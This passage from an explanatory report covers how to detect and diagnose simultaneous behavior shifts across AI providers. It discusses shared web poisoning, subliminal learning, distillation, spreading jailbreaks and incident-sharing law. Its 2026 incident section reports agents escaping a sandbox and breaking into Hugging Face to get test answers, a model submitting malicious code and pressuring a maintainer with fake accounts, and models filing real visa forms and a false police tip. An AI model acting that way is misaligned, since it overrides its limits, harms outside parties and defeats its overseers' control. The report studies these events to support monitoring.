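Like other pooled rules, DP-SUM-CUSUM can raise an alarm because of a single stream. It doesn't identify which streams changed, and Zhang and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

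After the alarm, the operator could publish each provider's CUSUM total with new noise. Each conversation affects only one provider's total, so publishing all five at ε = 0.4 would raise the bound on each conversation's privacy loss by only 0.4. The noise would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 nats. In the refusal example, a provider that had been at 6% for 5.7 days would have a total of about 5 nats, and an unaffected one would usually have about 1. The published totals would therefore show roughly how many providers had changed. But Dandapanthula and Ramdas's results on naming streams imply that 5 nats is too little evidence to name a particular company with confidence, so the operator would have to keep monitoring for another week or more before doing so.

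Each provider can also look at its own CUSUM without added noise, because it already has the data. After an alarm, a provider can check within minutes whether its model is probably among those that changed, but the other providers will find out only if it tells them.

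## Causes of simultaneous shifts and how to tell them apart

After an alarm, the tester knows roughly when the change happened and which providers it affected. She still has to find the cause, because the right response depends on it. A company can't do much about a news event, but it can stop using a contractor that supplied bad training data. Most causes leave recognizable traces in probes, logs, error records or release dates, but a few causes leave identical traces.

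### Users asking different questions

A provider's refusal rate depends on what users ask as well as on the model. Suppose a model refuses 40% of questions about a violent event and 3% of all others. If questions about the event make up 2.7% of conversations, the model refuses 4% overall. If a news story raises their share to 8.1%, the overall rate rises to 6%, although the model treats each kind of question as before. The story reaches the users of all five providers, so the refusal rates in all five logs rise within a day or two and fall back as interest fades.

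If only the questions have changed, refusal rates on fixed probes stay the same, so probes are the quickest check. A provider with only its logs can weight this week's refusal rate for each topic by last month's mix of topics. In the example, the result is still 4%. This correction fails if the questions within a topic have become more provocative. In that case, the provider can rerun a sample of last month's prompts on the current model and a sample of this week's prompts on last month's model. If only the questions have changed, both models will refuse 4% of the old prompts and 6% of the new ones.

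### Cloud and network failures

Competing AI companies often depend on the same suppliers of servers and network services. One is Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. On November 18, 2025, a fault there disrupted websites around the world. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows. This doubled the size of a file used by Cloudflare's bot-detection software. The file then exceeded the software's size limit, and the software crashed across the network. Customers saw the first errors at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

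OpenAI (2025) reported errors on its websites, including ChatGPT's, from about 11:30 to 14:40 UTC and blamed a faulty configuration at an outside networking provider. IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025), a copy of Anthropic's status notices, shows that Claude's website had an outage of about three hours the same day, which Anthropic attributed to a third-party vendor. Neither company named Cloudflare in its notice. The times and the fault OpenAI described closely match Cloudflare's account. The date and length of Claude's outage also fit, but they are weaker evidence.

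OpenAI's websites failed that day, but its API and mobile apps kept working, so a tester who sent her probes through the API would have noticed nothing. An outage like this normally produces missing answers instead of different ones, and it starts and stops abruptly. But if the tester's software counts an error page as a refusal, the outage will look like a synchronized shift, so she should record errors separately.

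Cloudflare's engineers misread the evidence at first, even though they had full access to their systems. The system produced a new file every five minutes, and early in the outage some files were good and some were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This looked more like an attack than an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, coincidentally went down at the same time, which led some of the team to suspect that an attacker was targeting both.

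Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports a more recent case, in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on September 3, 2026. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, blamed an outage at its computing center in Memphis. SpaceXAI also apologized to "impacted compute partners", but public information did not confirm a common cause.

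The starting times don't show whether the companies' problems had a shared cause. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), another copy of Anthropic's notices, dates the start of Claude's problems to 13:26, apparently in UTC, which is 77 minutes before OpenAI's routing error began. One supplier's failure could have affected the companies at different times, or people who couldn't use one chatbot could have overloaded another. To test for a shared failure, an investigator would need to know which companies rented capacity from the same supplier and whether that supplier's other customers had errors at the same time.

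Faulty hardware or serving software can also change a model's answers without raising an error, as in the Anthropic bugs of 2025. If the tester suspects a particular cloud company, she can run an open-weight model on its servers and compare the answers with those of the same model on her own computer.

### Releases and policy changes

Companies may also change their models in the same week for reasons of their own. Besides the busy release seasons described earlier, a widely reported lawsuit or a new law about to take effect may lead them all to tighten their rules. The retirement of an old model can also prompt several companies to change at once, as may have happened at the three DeepSeek hosts.

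A release usually causes a lasting step in the data. If the provider still offers the earlier dated version, the tester can send it the same probes. If the alias has gone from 4% to 6% while the earlier version is still at 4%, the new version is responsible. But if the provider has put a new filter in front of all its models, the dated version's results will change too. A provider can also edit its chatbot's system prompt, which would change the answers on its website but not those from its API. Comparing the alias, the dated version and the website shows roughly where in the provider's system the change happened, but not why the provider made it.

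### Shared web sources

Many chatbots search the web before they answer. If they find the same false page, they may all start repeating it, and anyone who can publish a page can plant a falsehood this way.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of shared false information in a simulated market. Language models traded a single asset alongside "noise traders", simple programs that placed random orders. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 and later fell to 90. Each model saw a noisy estimate of it. Without misleading information, the models pushed the price toward the true value, and the average gap between the two shrank as models replaced noise traders.

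Ross and colleagues then showed every model eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. When models did all the trading, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction under neutral commentary, but under the false commentary only 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

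The experiment shows that the same text can mislead models from two companies. It does not show what happens when several companies' models trade together, because each market contained models from only one family. Some of the effect may have come from the models following instructions, since the comments also told them to trade on the lower estimate.

A falsehood on the web should affect only related prompts, and only when search is on, so the tester can send each probe both with search on and with it off. She can also give the pages that the chatbots cite to her local control model. If the control starts to repeat the claim, the pages alone are enough to explain the shift. The comparison with search on and off works only until companies train new models on the false page, because those models may repeat the claim even without search.

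The size of the shift at each provider also helps show whether web content caused it, because some models rely on search more than others. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, asked OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to recommend products with web search on. Of the brands Claude models recommended, 43% to 52% appeared nowhere in the recorded search queries or results, compared with 8% to 29% for GPT models. The models probably knew these brands from training, although they may also have read unrecorded pages. A false page should therefore affect GPT's recommendations more than Claude's. If both shift equally, the web is a less likely cause.

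Jack and colleagues compared GPT-5.4-mini with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 215 prompts. Their main finding was that the two providers' models recommend different brands but leave out the same ones. On average, 35% of the brands recommended by at least one model were recommended by both. When the same model was given a prompt again, this overlap was between 50% and 61%.

A further analysis covered 7,763 cases in which neither provider recommended a particular brand for a particular prompt. It sorted each provider's result by whether the brand never came up, came up in the search but not in the answer, or was in the answer without a recommendation. The two providers' results matched in 95.1% of cases, but 93.0% would have matched by chance because most brands never came up with either provider. In the 450 cases where a brand came up with at least one provider, the results matched only 14.9% of the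 time.

The agreement on omissions therefore consists almost entirely of brands that neither system found. That agreement was 99.6% for regional companies and 81% for market leaders. A tester should expect two chatbots to overlook the same obscure company. If both had regularly recommended a brand and then dropped it in the same week, that would be much more informative.

### Shared training data and contractors

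AI companies train their models on much of the same public text, and they may buy examples and ratings from the same contractors. Suppose a contractor supplies several companies with examples that wrongly treat ordinary medical questions as dangerous. Each company's model will start refusing such questions when the company releases a version trained on them. The refusals will appear with search on or off and last until the company retrains the model. Because companies release models at different times, the shifts may be spread over months.

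Similar behavior is poor evidence of a shared contractor, because capable models behave similarly anyway. In a separate experiment, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied in price trend, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between price and value. They averaged five answers per scenario, removed the part of each model's trades that the gap could explain, and correlated the remainder for each of the 21 pairs of models.

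Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations on both of the general capability measures used. Capability and shared provider together accounted for 48% of the variation in correlation between pairs with one measure and 58% with the other, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies does not address the main source of correlation.

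The correlation limits how far errors cancel when many models act together. If each model's remaining behavior has variance σ² and the average correlation between models is ρ, then for N models

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. In this experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half of the variance.

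The finding about shared providers is less secure than the one about capability. The models that Ross and colleagues list come from four companies, two from each, so a panel of seven has only three pairs from the same company. The 21 pairs also overlap, because each model belongs to six of them, which makes the p-values smaller than they should be. The adjustment also did not remove all sensible reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions, and more capable models may simply have reacted to these more consistently.

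To narrow down the cause of a correlation, Ross and colleagues also divide each model's remaining behavior into a part shared within its model family, a part shared by all models because of their common environment, and a random part. Suppose these have variances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The correlation is then 0.5 between two models in the same family and 0.3 between models from different families. If a news story raises the environmental variance to 1.3, the correlation rises to 0.75 within a family and 0.65 between families. If a change within each family instead raises the family variance to 1.2, the correlation within a family still rises to 0.75, but the correlation between families falls to 0.15.

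The correlation between different companies' models therefore rises in the first case and falls in the second. But a contractor that supplied every company would add to the part that all models share, just as a web page would. The comparison can therefore separate causes within one company from industry-wide causes, but it cannot separate two industry-wide causes.

### One model trained on another's answers

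A company may train its model on the answers of a competitor's model, with or without permission, though companies have begun to cooperate against unauthorized copying. In this form of distillation, the "student" model can easily learn the visible habits of its "teacher". If the teacher's answers include many refusals, the student will probably refuse more often too.

A student model can also acquire traits that nobody can see in its training text. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student often named the owl as its favorite animal.

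They concluded that hidden traits pass from teacher to student only if both start from the same base model. A theoretical argument supports this. If the two models start with the same weights, then under certain conditions a training step on the teacher's output moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the output is about. If this limit held without exception, hidden traits could not pass between unrelated models such as Claude and GPT.

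Later work suggests that transfer between unrelated models is possible but usually weaker. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, and that one model's direction matches another model's output less well.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the limit directly with small open models. They varied the starting weights, the order of the training data, the training text, the size and the architecture, and found some transfer in every case. They counted how often a student favored the teacher's animal more than any of the untreated control students did:

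| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

When students instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But a company that copies a competitor's closed model will usually have only its text. Most of the detailed experiments also used models with 160 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student's general language ability suffered.

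Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of a student's weights. They attributed it to LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead. Feng and colleagues at first saw something similar. After training on about 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights adjusted did so 3% of the time. But with far more data, adjusting all the weights can also transfer the preference. Tang and colleagues observed transfer without LoRA as well, so the effect is not confined to that method.

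If a student model copies a teacher, the student should shift only at a release that follows the teacher's shift. It may also begin to share the teacher's unusual answers. Neither sign proves copying, because two models can share unusual answers after both learned from a third, and one can shift later because its company was slower to use the same data.

### One attack on many models

If someone publishes a wording that gets several companies' models to ignore their safety rules, users of all those models may try it within days. The logs will then contain fewer refusals or more harmful answers, even though the models haven't changed. In the experiment with false market comments, for example, a single text worked on models from two companies.

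Fixed probes will not detect a new attack because they do not contain its wording. To check for one, the tester can add the wording to some of her probes and send them to the current models and to earlier dated versions. If the attack also works on the earlier versions, the weakness is old but newly discovered. Providers can search their logs for nearly identical text from many accounts.

The companies' response may cause a second synchronized shift. If all five tighten their filters in the same week, their models may also start refusing harmless requests that resemble the attack. The fixed probes may then show a rise in refusals even though they did not detect the attack itself.

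### Coordination between models

Models coordinate when they act together because each one responds to the others' actual or expected behavior. They might exchange messages while working on a shared task, or follow the same rule without any contact.

The experiments described so far show that models can act alike without coordinating. The traders in Ross and colleagues' market sent each other no messages, but most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders under the false commentary were wrong in the same way. In subliminal learning, a trait passed from one model to another through data that looked harmless, but the researchers had put the trait into the first model and arranged the training. Neither experiment tested whether different companies' models would coordinate on their own.

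None of the real incidents is a documented case of coordination between deployed models either. The companies attributed the outages of 2025 and 2026 to technical faults, and the cause of the shift in the 2024 election study is unknown.

Coordination could produce almost any statistical pattern, so a pattern alone cannot confirm it. An experimenter could test the models separately, then let them communicate, and then delay or replace their messages. If the shared behavior appears only when the real messages get through, it depends on communication. This experiment would not detect models that follow a common rule without contact. For models already in use, an investigator would need records of their messages or of the reasoning that led to their actions.

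### Diagnosing the refusal example

Suppose weekly refusals at all five providers rise from 56 to 84 out of 1,400 answers to the fixed probes. The table shows the results we would expect from each cause. The control is the unchanged model, which runs on the tester's own computer without web access.

| Cause | Probes, search off | Probes, search on | Control | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester's own prompts or software | Rise | Rise | Rise | When the tester changes them |
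| Users' questions | No change | Usually no change | No change | After a news event |
| Cloud or network failure | Errors or no change | Errors or no change | No change | Minutes to hours |
| Shared web source | No change | Rise | No change | After the page appears |
| Attack spreading among users | No change | No change | No change | After the method becomes known |
| Similar policies | Rise | Rise | No change | At releases or unannounced updates |
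| Shared training data or contractor | Rise | Rise | No change | At releases or unannounced updates |
| Training on another model's answers | Rise | Rise | No change | At releases, after the other model changes |
| Coordination | Unknown | Unknown | No change | Unknown |

The tester first checks her own equipment. The control refused 55 probes this week. If a change in the prompts or scoring had raised its true refusal rate to 6%, a count that low would occur less than once in 1,000 weeks. A network failure is also unlikely, because her records show no increase in errors and she has read the new refusals and found them genuine. Because the probes are fixed, the rise can't come from a change in users' questions or an attack spreading among users.

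She then compares the results with web search on and off. Each provider refused about 84 probes both ways, so the extra refusals don't require web search. If the count had stayed at 56 with search off, she would have looked next at the pages the models cited.

Looking at the individual probes narrows the possible causes further. At every provider, the 28 extra refusals come from the same four probes, each refused on all seven days. All four are questions about safe doses of common medicines, and every model had answered them until this week.

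Providers A, B and C released new versions during the week. Their previous dated versions still answer the four probes, so the new versions are responsible. D and E announced nothing, but their dated versions now refuse the probes as well, so these two companies probably added a filter or updated a model. The tester now knows that all five companies changed something in their own systems, but similar policies, shared training data, copying and coordination all remain possible explanations.

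The overlap between providers may be weaker evidence of a common source than it seems, because companies don't choose at random. If they did, two companies would almost never pick the same four of the 190 probes that the models normally answer, since there are about 53 million ways to choose four. But if ten of the probes concern medicine doses and both companies had decided to be stricter about doses, there would be only 210 ways. If four of those ten involve the most dangerous medicines, two careful companies might well arrive at the same four independently.

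The tester can write new probes to find where each model begins to refuse. Suppose all five refuse a question that gives the dose in milligrams but answer when the same dose is in grams. No sensible policy would make that distinction, so flawed training examples or copying would become more likely explanations than five separate policy decisions. She still would not know which. The changes came too close together for the companies to have copied them from one another in turn, but all five could have trained earlier on answers from the same sixth model.

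To narrow down the cause, an investigator would need each company's record of policy changes, its list of data suppliers, and the datasets used for each version. If all five companies had used the same set of examples from one contractor, those examples would be the most likely cause. Even then, the companies might have adopted similar policies first and ordered the examples to carry them out. A company could test whether the examples caused the refusals by retraining its model without them and sending it the four probes again.

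## How companies and governments share incident information

AI companies share some information with each other and with governments, mostly about serious events such as an agent breaking into another company's computers. A recipient who got comparable information from several companies might notice, without sending any probes, that their models' behavior had changed at the same time. But no known channel gives an investigator all the company records needed to explain why five models began refusing the same four probes.

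The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting in its slides for a government workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notice, usually from a company to an authority, within a set time after a qualifying event. A monitor for synchronized shifts would depend on information sharing because it needs data before anyone knows something is wrong. Most of the recent laws and federal plans concern incident reporting.

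### What AI companies tell each other

In March 2025, all the Forum's member companies signed an agreement to exchange information about advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) or poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it
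- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously

Sharing is voluntary and was at first limited to members, which in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The announcement sets no deadlines. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* reported that the details of how companies were using the agreement were unclear.

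The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, under arrangements meant to keep the material confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. The Forum also planned to try sharing with non-member companies. The update doesn't say how many exchanges took place or how long they took.

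This exchange would help most after someone has noticed an anomaly. If refusals suddenly fell in several companies' logs, the Forum's jailbreak collection might contain the wording responsible. It would be less useful for detecting the anomaly, because a description of a jailbreak doesn't show how often people use it. Suppose provider A sends a new jailbreak to the other four, and all five search their logs for it. Each company would learn only its own count. All five would have to share their weekly counts, along with the number of conversations they had searched, before anyone could see whether the attack was spreading at every company at once.

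In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began exchanging information about attempts to copy their models. This is closer to cross-provider monitoring because a copier can spread its requests over many accounts at several companies, although the companies are tracking the behavior of customers rather than models.

A small trial in 2025 came closer still. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic, with each other's consent, ran their internal safety tests from the outside on each other's public models. If they had repeated the same tests every month with frozen prompts, they would have had the beginnings of a shared panel.

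Cooperation among the largest companies has since become more regular. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. The Information reports that the three companies are planning a standards body that would operate without government oversight. Even if it collected no data, such a body could write the shared definitions that companies need for joint counts, such as what qualifies as a refusal.

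The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed another channel, an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC) led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies already have such centers. When a member reports an attack, the center removes identifying details if necessary and warns the other members. The proposed center would send information about AI security threats to operators of critical infrastructure. It could quickly pass on a warning about a shared attack, but it would need a broader mandate to collect refusal rates.

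### When competition law lets rivals exchange data

Competing companies have to be careful about what they share. In the US, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal per se, whatever the justification. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would probably pass that test, but warns against exchanging commercially sensitive details, such as prices or planned release dates.

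A monitor would need release dates, since a new version is the most common innocent explanation for a shift. Providers can report each release after it happens, when competitors can no longer use the date to plan their own. If each provider uses a fixed sample of 10,000 conversations, as in the earlier example, the data it shares won't reveal its market share.

A former US policy for the health care industry used aggregation, delay and a neutral intermediary to reduce the risk. From 1996 until 2023, when they withdrew the policy, the antitrust agencies normally did not challenge a survey of hospitals' prices or wages if it met certain conditions. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five health care providers, with no provider contributing more than 25% of the data, and it had to be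 impossible to work out any one provider's figures from the results.

Each condition makes it harder for rivals to coordinate. Only the third party sees the individual figures. Old data are less useful for setting next month's prices. A combined figure hides each company's prices, so a company that secretly undercuts the others is harder to catch. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also treat aggregated and historical data as less risky.

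Five AI providers that each contribute 10,000 conversations would each supply 20% of the data, which exactly meets the numerical conditions. If one left, the other four would no longer meet them. A three-month delay would defeat the purpose of the monitor, which could detect a rise from 4% to 6% within days. But the rule concerned prices and wages. A refusal rate reveals much less about a company's commercial plans, and any customer can estimate it, so a one-week delay should be easier to justify. Secure aggregation could partly replace the third party by revealing only the total.

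Even with an intermediary, an arrangement's legality also depends on what the companies agree to do with a warning. Felstead examines a proposal by Alaga and Schuett (2023) for AI companies to pause development when any company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. A company that decides on its own to pause faces little antitrust risk because it has made no agreement. A contract among rivals to pause together looks like a limit on output and could be illegal per se. The risk remains if each company instead promises a shared auditor that it will pause whenever the auditor reports a competitor's failure, though the companies would have better legal arguments. Obeying a legal requirement to pause would not violate antitrust law. A cross-provider monitor would therefore be legally safest if it only sent warnings and let each company decide how to respond.

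The companies seem less worried. Lehane said that OpenAI sees no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't have to wait for an exemption. Felstead agrees that much of this cooperation is probably legal but expects uncertainty to discourage it. The US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and private parties can sue even if the agencies don't object.

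The companies' confidence looks justified for a monitor that exchanges only past refusal counts, and they can reduce the remaining risk. One option Felstead describes is to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department would probably respond to a plan. Another is to use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to apply the rule of reason to certain joint research done under a contract. Companies that notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The law covers collecting and analyzing research information but excludes most exchanges about prices, sales and marketing.

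Congress could also create an exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies exchanging information about cyber threats. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would do the same for information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. By September 2026, lawmakers had added it to an annual defense bill, according to Claims Journal's source. The exemption would probably not cover an unexplained rise in refusals of medical questions.

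### What the law requires companies to report

The main AI laws in Europe and the US require the developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
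| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York State | 72 hours |

The EU law requires companies only to report serious incidents without undue delay. The deadlines come from the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories also send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

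All these deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident or establishes that it occurred, so a company that takes three months to notice a problem can still report it on time.

The American thresholds for mandatory reporting are high. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The synchronized rise in refusals would not qualify under any of these laws unless it led to serious harm.

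California's law also provides for reports that are closer to routine monitoring. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about incidents. The law exempts the companies' reports from public records requests. The state could use the summaries to compare companies over time, but each company assesses its own risks by its own methods, so changes in the summaries may reflect changes in the methods. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, concludes that the state still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

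Information that reaches one authority may also never reach another. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict what agencies can do with companies' assessments of internal use. The EU law allows its authorities to share confidential information with other countries only under agreements that protect it. California could hear about an incident at one company and the European AI Office about a similar one at another, without either learning of the other's incident.

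A federal law could bring the reports together. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with provisions on transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. In September, Claims Journal described the chances of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year as slim.

### The White House accord and the federal process

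For now, the federal government relies mostly on promises. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026, a four-point agreement that emphasizes independent audits and strong internal controls. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business develops Grok. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

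In early December, the companies agreed on dates for carrying this out. Stan reports that by December 31 each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

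None of these dated commitments requires a company to exchange data with another. An auditor could compare several companies if they all hired it and their contracts let it apply the same measurements to each. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators stronger access, with offices, badges and laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. A team working inside both companies could learn of a problem at each within days, though it would need permission to tell one company about the other.

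The White House's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on the December and January deadlines with the companies and is also working on incident reports. In October, it told developers to disclose incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). At its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The task force has 120 days for its work, starting from that meeting on October 15, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027.

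The following day, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a control incident as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Under the guidance, companies should notify the government, coordinate with affected parties and share information publicly.

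This definition is much broader than the state laws' in one respect, because it doesn't require harm. But it leaves out many possible causes of a synchronized shift. If an attacker targets five companies' models with the same hidden instruction, the agents' actions count as instructed, so the attack is not treated primarily as a control incident. A model that starts refusing harmless medical questions also falls outside the definition, because it hasn't broken through any controls.

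The guidance also recommends that each organization set its own criteria and severity scores, and leaves severity scores for future work. Until there is a common scale, one company may rate an incident "serious" that another would rate "moderate". If two companies' scores rose in the same month, the government couldn't tell whether their agents were behaving worse or the companies had become stricter.

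Some of the recommended practices would be more useful in an investigation, such as sending agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway and, as Hoefer notes, keeping tamper-resistant logs. These records could help show whether agents from different companies had exchanged messages, which is among the hardest causes of correlation to establish from outside.

Ordinary cyberattacks have a separate reporting process. A planned rule would require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. In July 2026, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (SC Media, 2026) reported that the agency expected to finish the rule by September. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that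 the rule was still waiting for White House review on November 10. Congress passed the underlying law in 2022, so even a well-understood reporting system can take years to set up.

### How the channels worked in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how long information takes to get out. In July, OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off safety filters and confined the agents to a system without internet access. Arnold and Llerena describe how the agents exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to get the answers to the test.

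Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena still wanted to know, among other things, how long OpenAI had taken to detect the breach.

The same month, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm and analyzed the episode in an October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*.

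On October 9, Anthropic disclosed other unintended actions. In one test, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. Hoefer reports that the model filed 20 incomplete applications across May and August and that the department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police.

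| Incident | When it happened | When somebody noticed | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | By mid-July | Hugging Face, by July 16 | July 16, and July 21 for OpenAI's role |
| UK AI Security Institute test | July | Unclear | Full analysis in October |
| False visa applications | May and August | Unclear | October |
| False police tip | July | Late September | Police in early October, public on October 9 |

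The police tip is the clearest example of detection taking longer than reporting. Anthropic took about two months or more to detect the incident, then informed the police within about two weeks. A 15-day deadline that starts at detection would have changed little. Better detection would have done far more than a shorter deadline to provide an early warning.

In the Hugging Face case, the victim could see that an AI agent had attacked it but, as far as is publicly known, could not tell whose agent it was. If agents from two providers had attacked different victims that week, the victims' reports alone would not have shown whether the agents came from one provider or two.

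The laws had little effect on what the public learned. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, notes that California officials considered the Hugging Face incident below the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. According to the brief, people learned of the recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators.

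GovAI recommends requiring reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, rules on what data companies must preserve, more reliable ways to establish whose agent was responsible, and follow-up to make sure companies fix the failures. To encourage early and candid reports, it suggests trying safe harbors, which protect companies from some legal consequences of what they disclose.

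Hoefer warns that a candid report can help someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident, a problem safe harbors are meant to address. The Frontier Model Forum advised in May against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis and against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting duties. For cases where rapid reporting would interfere with containing the damage, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the problem.

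GovAI's proposal to include near misses would probably help cross-provider monitoring most, because it would produce many more reports. But even a complete collection of near misses would leave out changes that nobody considers dangerous.

### Why incident reports cannot replace routine statistics

At least three of the events happened or came to light in July 2026: the Hugging Face attack, the UK test and the police tip. They involved models from two providers. The timing could mean that both companies' models had become more reckless at once, but the safeguards were off in both the OpenAI test and the UK test, and companies and governments may have been running more of these tests that summer. To find out, one would need to know how many tests they ran each month and how many went wrong, but the reports don't include the monthly number of tests.

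The number of reports depends on much more than the model:

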